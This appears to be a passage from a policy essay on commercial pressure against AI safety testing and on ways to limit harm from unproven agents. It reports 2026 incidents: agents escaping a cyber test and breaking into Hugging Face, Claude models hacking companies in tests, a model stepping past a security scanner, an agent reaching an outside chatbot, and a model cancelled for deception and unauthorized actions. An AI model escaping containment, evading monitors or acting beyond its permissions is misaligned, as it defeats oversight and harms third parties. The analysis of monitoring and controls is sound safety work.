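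Even rapid progress in safety might not stop companies from racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies whose technology becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed as safety research advances. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but even if it moves almost as fast as the companies can, they still race when the risk is low enough. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because one company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

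Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reject a straight-line extrapolation of the reliability trend they measured, which would make agents fully reliable in three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last. Even if agents did improve that quickly, someone would still have to show that they had become that reliable.

### When delay also causes harm

Some people accept that companies will deploy AI before verifying it, but think this may be for the best because delay also harms people. Waymo estimates that its cars have already prevented hundreds of injury crashes. Many of those crashes would have happened if the company had waited for statistical proof that its cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

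This is a good reason to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from releasing. But the companies in the game consider only their own profits and liability, so when d is 2, they release the agent whether a delay would increase or reduce deaths.

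## What companies and regulators have done when release and testing conflicted

AI companies don't publish what they expect to gain from an early release, but the sums involved are very large. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, or nearly $4 billion a day. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, and they need steadily better models to justify those prices. They also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Yet both companies have written policies for managing the risks of models whose safeguards aren't ready. Their actions since 2025 are therefore a rough test of the prediction that companies will release first.

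### Months of testing cut to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the matter described the tests to the Financial Times as shorter, less thorough and less well resourced.

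OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for tests a program can grade, but automation helps less when an expert has to try one approach after another to find out whether a model will give dangerous help. Complaints about the schedule can't show that longer tests would have caught anything.

A few days later, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Goldman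 and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same update.

The clause about rivals has some logic, because if attackers can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with the same abilities adds less danger than the first did. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standards of all the others. The clause shows that OpenAI expected this pressure, but not that it has lowered a safeguard in response. OpenAI would also make the decision internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

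### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required a pause "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

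Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It told reporters that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It said that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In the two-firm game, a company releases because it would lose money by testing alone. Anthropic claimed that the public would also be worse off if it paused alone.

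The claim could be true, although it is convenient for Anthropic. It depends on whether Anthropic's research and influence on other companies, as a frontier developer, reduce risk by more than its own models add. Nobody has measured either amount. The claim also leaves out that a promise to pause can make it safer for rivals to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, companies can safely stop when each can see that the other has stopped, and a published commitment makes stopping easier to see.

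Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the automatic pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much.

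Of the public cases, this one fits the economic argument best, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for changing its policy. But the change doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a model the old policy would have stopped.

### Models at work inside the companies

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them, and have sometimes done so before safeguards were in place. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that models inside the companies often haven't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

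Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic's Claude models also hacked three companies during tests, which ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

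OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that reduced safeguards allowed full testing of cyber risks. Testers can't find out what a model can do while a filter keeps stopping it. But this left the test's isolation as the main barrier, and the agents got through it. The incidents are therefore better evidence that testing can itself be dangerous than that OpenAI skipped tests to save time.

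In another case, a long-running model doing ordinary work at OpenAI took a series of steps to bypass a security scanner, and reported this both to the user and in its written reasoning. Each step could look acceptable by itself. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. Staff had been using the model before anyone knew it needed such monitoring.

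Internal use can speed up a company's research, so competition gives it a reason to start early even when no product is due. None of these accounts shows that this pressure was why the safeguards were missing.

### A cancelled model and two pauses

The best evidence that testing can take priority over release also comes from OpenAI. Within about three months, the company interrupted its work several times and cancelled a product.

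| 2026 | OpenAI's decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stop research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Announced 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks and keep the largest planned run on hold | The break-in, and early signs that a model called Astra had critical hacking abilities |
| September | Release GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards | A "Critical" rating for cybersecurity on 1 September |
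| 20 September to 1 October | Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research agent's limited access to the internet |
| 28 September | Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorized actions in tests |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while Ray says OpenAI won't release the model at all. On either account, a company under heavy competitive pressure withheld a major product because of its own test results.

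Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Customers therefore had new models to buy, and the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since come out. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product. OpenAI had good reason to look careful, too, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

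It also takes much less evidence to reject a model than to verify one. Three hundred tests will usually catch a model that deceives users in one conversation in 100, but will almost certainly miss one that does so in one conversation in a million. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will act on a bad result, but it doesn't show customers how reliable its passing models are. Jain's description of the bar as "extremely high" doesn't give outsiders a failure rate to check.

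The pauses followed incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the August pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It reported "great cost and delays" to research and said the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Until then, the monitoring hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools.

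The new controls didn't prevent another escape. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's later explanation, reports that on 20 September an agent in training used a badly configured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. It took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, the response took about five times as long as the company's rule allowed.

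OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had added blocks in two independent layers. At the time, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the announcement to a different set of incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. Outsiders did not learn the cause OpenAI now gives until almost two months later.

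A pause of this kind shows that a company will stop once something has gone wrong, which is useful but doesn't verify a system before it is used. A pause in training also doesn't necessarily delay a release. By Gangwar's dates, GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out during the September pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) similarly reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some releases but that neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails made such a pause unnecessary.

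### OpenAI's new reviews

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for moving a model from training to release. A safety review must now assess the model and its safeguards before the model moves from isolated research to staff use, and again before release to customers. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Before staff can use the model, it must pass tests of whether it evades security restrictions, including replays of past coding sessions. It then gets access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk.

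This partly answers Chan's complaint, because OpenAI now asks for evidence before internal use as well as before a sale. It has been less definite about how good the evidence must be. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like the one Waymo makes for its cars. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

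OpenAI also still judges itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organizations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone must also be able to make the company fix the problems they find.

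### European duties without finished standards

Governments have that power, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 was meant to use it. The law classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping to run a water supply. A company that sells a system for one of these uses has to manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Before the system goes on sale, the company must show that it has done all this. For most of the listed uses, the company carries out this assessment itself.

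The Act gives no failure rate, because a rate appropriate for a CV filter won't be appropriate for a water plant. Legislators left the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025, but they missed that date. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the law, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November, the Commission proposed to delay the duties until the standards were ready, subject to final deadlines.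 In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead. They delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

Legislators postponed the requirement for evidence but let companies continue selling new high-risk systems. There was a fair case for postponement, because without standards, thousands of companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and their assessments would have been hard to compare. But legislators could also have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards existed, as an aviation regulator would with an unfamiliar kind of engine. Other European laws, such as those on data protection and product safety, still apply in the meantime.

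The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but it's not entirely clear how they treat models that never go on sale. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the European and Californian laws in mind. The framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from evading oversight. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release mainly carried out the Hugging Face break-in. After the September pause, Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", Condon reports.

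### A certified aircraft that crashed twice

Civil aviation regulators have standards and powers that AI regulators lack, but these have not always prevented commercial pressure from compromising safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

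The error began with the specification, when Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The assumption about pilots therefore made the reliability requirement 10,000 times weaker. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing hadn't accounted for the many simultaneous alarms the pilots would face.

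Boeing had evidence against the assumption. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that competition with Airbus's A320neo put great pressure on Boeing's costs and schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything new in the cockpit.

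The Federal Aviation Administration relied partly on Boeing employees to check the design on its behalf, and the committee found that some of them failed to pass on important information. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that separate groups at the agency had received details of MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to understand how the details fit together. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

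The case is especially relevant to AI because the aircraft had passed certification. The committee noted that both Boeing and the regulator considered it compliant, and took this as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. More flight tests based on the same assumption about pilots might well have confirmed the wrong answer. OpenAI's reviews, or Europe's standards once they exist, could fail in the same way if a company has an interest in how the assessors classify a failure.

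Aviation also compares favourably with AI in its outside oversight. Regulators kept the MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months despite the cost to Boeing, and public investigators could demand the company's internal records. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September pause, which lasted less than two weeks.

### Counting decisions that nobody announced

Most of these cases are public because a company announced them or an employee talked to a reporter. A company has reason to publicize a pause that makes it look responsible, but if it releases a model after too little testing, the public may never hear of it unless the model fails badly. The 737 MAX case also reflects selection bias, since official inquiries follow crashes and not the many certifications that went well.

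The public doesn't know how often tests gave AI companies a reason to wait, so the number of cancelled models doesn't show how often companies overrode warnings. Suppose that companies made 50 release decisions in a year and cancelled one model. They overrode nine of ten warnings if tests had raised serious doubts about ten models, including the cancelled one, but none if tests had raised doubts only about the cancelled model.

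The cases aren't independent, either. OpenAI's August pause and its tighter rules were direct responses to the Hugging Face break-in, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while still under scrutiny for that break-in. All of these may be one company's response to a single incident, which gave it more to lose from another failure. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would cancel a model after two years without an incident, with shareholders to answer to and a rival's better model already on sale.

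These cases show that AI companies have sometimes held back a product because of tests, and that neither a written commitment nor a mature certification system can be relied on to withstand commercial pressure. There are too few cases to show how often that pressure prevails. To measure that, companies would have to record each decision to release a model or start using it internally, along with the limits they set beforehand, the test results and any objections they overruled. OpenAI's new reviews should produce most of those records, but outsiders could use them only if the company published the reviews that ended in a release as well as those that stopped one.

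## Limiting harm when reliability is unproven

A company that can't yet show its system is reliable can still release it with limits on what it may do, where and for whom. This risk control makes failures less harmful even when nobody knows how often they happen. The shop, for example, might at first let its agent refund only unopened items under $20.

### Frequency, severity and exposure

Risk here means expected harm, which the shop used earlier to set a limit on leaks:

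risk = frequency × severity × exposure

Frequency is the failure rate per action, severity is the average harm from a failure, and exposure is the number of actions. Tests, proofs and operating records mostly provide evidence about frequency. A company can reduce severity and exposure without learning anything new about the system.

Suppose the shop allows its agent 100 refunds a day of at most $20 each. If the agent fails on one in 1,000, the shop loses at most $2 a day on average. If it fails every time, the shop loses at most $2,000 a day. The owner can decide in advance, without estimating the failure rate, whether the business could survive that loss. This works only if the cap holds and a wrong refund does no harm beyond the money lost. If the agent attached another customer's bank details to the confirmation email, the cap wouldn't limit the damage.

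Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so capping the worst outcome can reduce risk more than lowering the failure rate. If 99 failures in 100 cost $5 and the other costs $50,000, the average failure costs about $505. Capping every loss at $100 brings that average down to about $6, which cuts the risk by a factor of 85, while halving the failure rate only cuts it by a factor of two.

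### Tasks, permissions and reversible actions

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components called guards. For example, an AI system might fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can then take over. Engineers can also change the job until a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track doesn't need AI to recognize other traffic. Similarly, the shop could have customers pick an order and a reason from a list before the agent sees the request.

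Limits on authority work the same way. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access like an untrusted software account's. The refund agent has to read orders and propose refunds, but it doesn't need access to bank details, and without that access it can't leak them, however often it misreads a request. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits on totals as well as single actions, because a $20 cap on each refund doesn't prevent 500 refunds of $20 to the same person.

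The shop can also delay actions so that it has time to cancel them. If it holds each refund for 24 hours, a mistake that someone notices within that time costs almost nothing. Other actions take effect immediately, such as answering a customer in a live chat, where the answer may be false. The shop can require an employee's approval for the most serious of these.

### Checking each action

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and fails on one in 1,000, or 10 a day. A separate check examines each action in advance and stops 90 percent of the failures, so one a day gets through. If 5 percent of actions are irreversible and fail as often as the others, an irreversible failure occurs about once every 20 days.

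That result depends on which failures the check catches. It might stop 90 percent of errors in general but miss all the ones this agent makes. All 10 failures would then get through, and an irreversible failure would occur every two days.

The claim that two systems fail independently therefore needs evidence, like any other claim about reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it naive to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000 to get one in 100 million, because some situations are hard to interpret and both systems may fail in them. Validating independence would take an impractical number of tests. If nobody knows how the failures overlap, the only safe assumption is that both systems fail on the same cases, which leaves the combined rate at one in 10,000.

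A weaker claim about the check is easier to test. By the 3/p rule, if a check catches all 30 of a sample of the agent's real failures, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of such failures. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 actions will take about 30,000 actions to produce 30 failures, and someone has to find those failures without relying on the check. Testers could plant errors instead, but these may be easier to catch than the agent's own.

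### When one model checks another

Language models are convenient checkers, but they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that when two models both get a benchmark question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agreement is higher for more accurate models and slightly higher for models from the same company.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Each claim came with its logical opposite, so a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one. Such contradictions are easy to spot, but when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look consistent. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but errors of this kind could still go undetected.

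A checker can also miss errors because it accepts almost everything. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which concerns questions about medical images, distinguishes this problem from a model's bias toward its own answers by comparing how often the model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. A shop could run the same comparison before using one model as both agent and checker. A stricter threshold may help if the model accepts too many wrong answers whatever their source, but the shop needs a different checker if the model is lenient mainly toward its own.

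Estimating the overlap from data is risky too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that a reliability bound based on a fitted model of how failures depend on one another can become less trustworthy as data accumulate. This happens because the allowance for chance shrinks while the error in the model's assumptions stays the same size. The paper offers a bound for chains of agents that doesn't assume their failures are independent.

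The best way to make a check more independent is to give it different information. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage with no new information only reprocesses what earlier stages had. A second model that reads the same chat may be misled by the same customer, while a program that looks up the original payment has a fact the chat can't change. Researchers are also developing protocols for overseeing untrusted models, which might deliberately try to get past a check.

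### Choosing how cautious to be

An agent can also pass a case to a person instead of acting. The shop must decide how unsure the agent has to be before it does this. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose that threshold from past cases.

The shop takes n past requests for which it knows the right decision and records the agent's confidence in each. It then tries different cutoffs, below which the agent hands the request to staff. The loss on a request is 1 if the agent makes a wrong decision alone and 0 otherwise. The shop picks the least cautious setting for which

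(n/(n+1)) × average loss + B/(n+1) ≤ target,

where B is the largest possible loss on one request. With 999 past requests, B = 1 and a target of 0.05, the average loss must be at most about 0.049, or 49 wrong decisions. The results might look like this:

| Hand over if confidence is below | Requests the agent decides alone | Wrong decisions | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 999 | 90 | No |
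| 60% | 880 | 64 | No |
| 70% | 780 | 49 | Yes |
| 80% | 610 | 27 | Yes |

The shop would choose 70 percent. The extra term B/(n+1) counts the next request as a wrong decision, bringing the total to 50 in 1,000. If the next request comes from the same mix as the past ones, it is equally likely to be any of those 1,000, so its chance of being one of the 50 is at most 5 percent. This limit holds however the agent works, though a poor agent will hand over more requests.

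The method still needs data. If the target is below B/(n+1), no cutoff can meet it, and the agent has to hand over every request. A target of one wrong decision in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 past requests. That is about a third of what the 3/p rule requires, because the method's guarantee is weaker.

Limits on severity are useful here because they lower B, the largest possible loss. Suppose the shop measures loss in dollars and a single mistake could cost up to $50,000. With 999 past requests, B/(n+1) is $50, so the shop can't guarantee an average loss below $50 per request. If it caps every loss at $20, that term falls to two cents.

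### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average loss on new cases like the past ones, and it no longer holds if conditions change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it also averages over the choice of past cases, so a user who draws an unusually easy sample may exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of polyps, with a target of missing 10 percent of the polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method missed an average of 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a hospital that calibrated once could easily have missed 11 percent.

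The target also applies to all requests, including those that staff handle. In the table, the agent's 49 errors are 4.9 percent of all 999 requests but 6.3 percent of the 780 it decides alone. The shop might prefer to limit the second figure. The original method can't guarantee that, because a higher cutoff may remove mostly right decisions and so raise the error rate among the rest. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases, but its guarantee is looser when adding or removing one past case would change the chosen cutoff a lot.

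An agent can have an acceptable average error rate and still fail often on a small group of dangerous requests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes this point about the details an agent fills in when it uses a software tool, such as the recipient or account for a payment. If 20 requests in 1,000 involve a new bank account and the agent gets half of them wrong, that adds only 1 percentage point to its overall error rate. The paper sets a separate error limit for each type of detail. But each limit requires past cases of that type, and with only 20 cases the strictest possible limit is 1/21, about 4.8 percent.

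### Results with language models

*Conformal Risk Control* predates the current generation of AI agents. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applied its method to balancing competing objectives in language models, and several 2026 papers tested that method or closely related ones on answers and actions.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used it to decide which answers to maths problems a small model should submit. They measured doubt by how low a probability the model had assigned to the least likely tenth of the words and symbols in its answer. With 300 past problems and a target of 6.5 percent for wrong submissions, these fell from 30.3 to 5.8 percent of problems on a hard set. Correct submissions also fell, from 29.3 to 16.7 percent, so the model withheld about one right answer for every two wrong ones. Of 36 combinations of model, length limit and target, 28 met the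 target on new problems. A guarantee about averages allows such misses, so a company that needs its own system to stay within a limit should set its target well below that limit.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated how many cases a system has to decline. If its error rate is μ and the target among the cases it answers is α, the share is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

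A model that gets 24 percent of cases wrong must decline at least 15.6 percent of them to reduce errors among its answers to 10 percent, even if it could identify its own errors perfectly. Real confidence scores are much less accurate. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, with target error rates of up to 20 percent, and even the best statistical bound could certify only 80 of them. All 80 stayed within their targets on new cases from the same source. When Kotte moved calibrated systems to different data, 14 of 16 missed the target. A monitor that was given the right answer to every case, including those the system declined, stayed within the target on all 16. The shop could get such answers from the staff who handle the declined requests.

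For actions, the evidence is more mixed. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) adds a risk score to an agent that operates a phone. When the score for a tap is too high, a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop. On 150 tasks that involved some danger, the system scored 80 percent for intervening correctly, against 44 percent for the agent alone. But its rate of harmful actions was 4.4 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the agent alone. The results support the claim that the system intervenes better, but don't yet show that it reduces harm. The tasks also came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

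### Releasing in stages

A staged release increases exposure as evidence accumulates. The shop might start with 300 refunds of up to $20. If none goes wrong, the 3/p rule supports a failure rate below one in 100, and the shop could move on to 3,000. An agent that fails just under once in 100 would make about 30 mistakes in that stage, so the shop also needs a rule for when to stop.

Suppose the shop pauses the agent at the third failure in a batch of 1,000 requests. An agent that fails on one request in 100 will trigger the pause in 99.7 percent of batches, while one that fails on one in 1,000 will trigger it in only 8 percent. With a $20 cap, three failures cost at most $60.

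The rule works only if the shop learns of failures quickly. If customers take a month to report wrong refunds, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on one in 100 will make about 300 more mistakes before the first report arrives. So each stage has to last longer than failures take to appear, even if the agent could handle all of that stage's requests in an afternoon. Konrad and colleagues recommend that the operator write down in advance what would trigger a system's withdrawal, name the person who decides, and record how long action takes after a trigger. Action can be slower than hoped. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop a training run in September 2026.

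Staged deployment helps less when a single failure would be a disaster. As with driverless cars, each period without a failure can help justify the next, but evidence from before deployment has to justify the first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a conventional system that has to last 100,000 hours in its first year. If engineers already have strong evidence that the design is free of faults, 10,000 hours of testing can be enough. That evidence comes from understanding the design, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI systems may not qualify for the shorter test.

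An update raises the same question on a smaller scale, because the shop has records only for the old version. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for using such records to decide how far a new version may depart from a safe old one. Suppose the old agent approved a certain kind of refund 2 percent of the time and the new one would approve it 60 percent of the time, which is 30 times as often. If the old records justify only five times the old rate, the method limits the new agent to roughly 10 percent. The calculation assumes that customers haven't changed. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate limits even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work.

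### What limits cost

Risk control faces the same economic pressure as testing, because every limit makes the system less useful. At the 70 percent cutoff, the refund agent hands about 22 percent of requests to staff. With 10,000 requests a day and five minutes for each, that is about 183 hours of work a day, or 23 full-time employees. A rival without such a cutoff doesn't have to pay for that work, so it can charge less.

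But limits usually cost a company less than waiting. In the earlier game between two companies, if one releases immediately, the other earns 1 by testing first and 4 − d by releasing too, where d is its expected liability. Suppose the second company could also release with limits that reduce its earnings from 4 to 3 and its expected liability from d to d/4. A limited release would earn it 3 − d/4, which is more than 4 − d when d is above about 1.3. Testing first beats an unlimited release only when d is above 3. A moderate liability may therefore be enough to make a company accept limits even if it is too small to make the company wait.

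Keeping the limits in place is harder, because after a year without a serious mistake, the cap and the staff reviews look like waste. But the agent achieved that record under those limits, so it may be weak evidence of how the agent would perform without them. If the limits stopped 90 percent of the agent's failures, removing them would let ten times as many through. The shop can learn how many failures the limits stop only if it logs them.

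### Controls that fail

The controls need verifying too, but the simplest ones are much easier to verify than the agent. When a control is ordinary code, a programmer can prove that it works, for example that a payment gate never releases more than $20. Showing that a second model or a human reviewer catches 90 percent of errors takes far more evidence. An employee who reviews 1,000 actions a day, 999 of them fine, may stop reading them closely.

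Even a correct guard fails if its information is wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same problem. Similarly, the shop's gate compares each refund with the order record, so it offers no protection if the agent can edit that record.

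Most of these controls also need a point at which software can block, delay or reverse an action. A shop has such a point for refunds because they pass through a payment system. The developer of a general-purpose model can make it decline some questions about medicine doses, but if the model answers, the developer can't cap or reverse the dose that someone then takes.

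## Waiting, precaution and the cost of delay

When a developer can't limit the harm its model might do, it can hold the model back until it has better evidence. The delay protects people if the model is unreliable, but otherwise it deprives them of something useful without making them safer. The best-known rule for such decisions is the precautionary principle, a name people use for at least three different rules.

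### Three precautionary principles

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This allows a government to act before anyone has proved harm, but doesn't specify which measures to take. A government could require shops to log their AI agents' wrong refunds, or ban the agents altogether.

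The second version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the new technology. The shop would have to show that its agent stays within some limit, such as one wrong refund in 1,000. The third version forbids deployment without proof of safety. If that means proof that the agent will never fail, no amount of testing can provide it, because the bound from the 3/p rule never reaches zero.

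Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use the mild version of the precautionary principle to argue, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They note that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is likely, only that nobody can rule it out. They also acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

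The evidence for loss of control is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties, such as strategic deception, that could let AI systems escape human control. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. In their view, precaution calls for better evaluations rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

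They also warn that researchers may have no responsible way to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. For example, the most realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would be to let it try. If the burden of proof requires developers to supply such evidence, it may amount to a ban.

Putting the burden of proof on critics is also a problem, because AI companies hold much of the evidence. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares them with tobacco companies, which spent decades casting doubt on the harm from smoking. It quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Demanding proof of safety would similarly delay AI.

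Hiscott proposes regulating how companies work before restricting what they may sell. Companies would have to register their models, document risks and monitor effects on the public. This is a sensible way to get evidence, but someone still has to decide what to do when the evidence is unfavorable.

### The objection that delay is also risky

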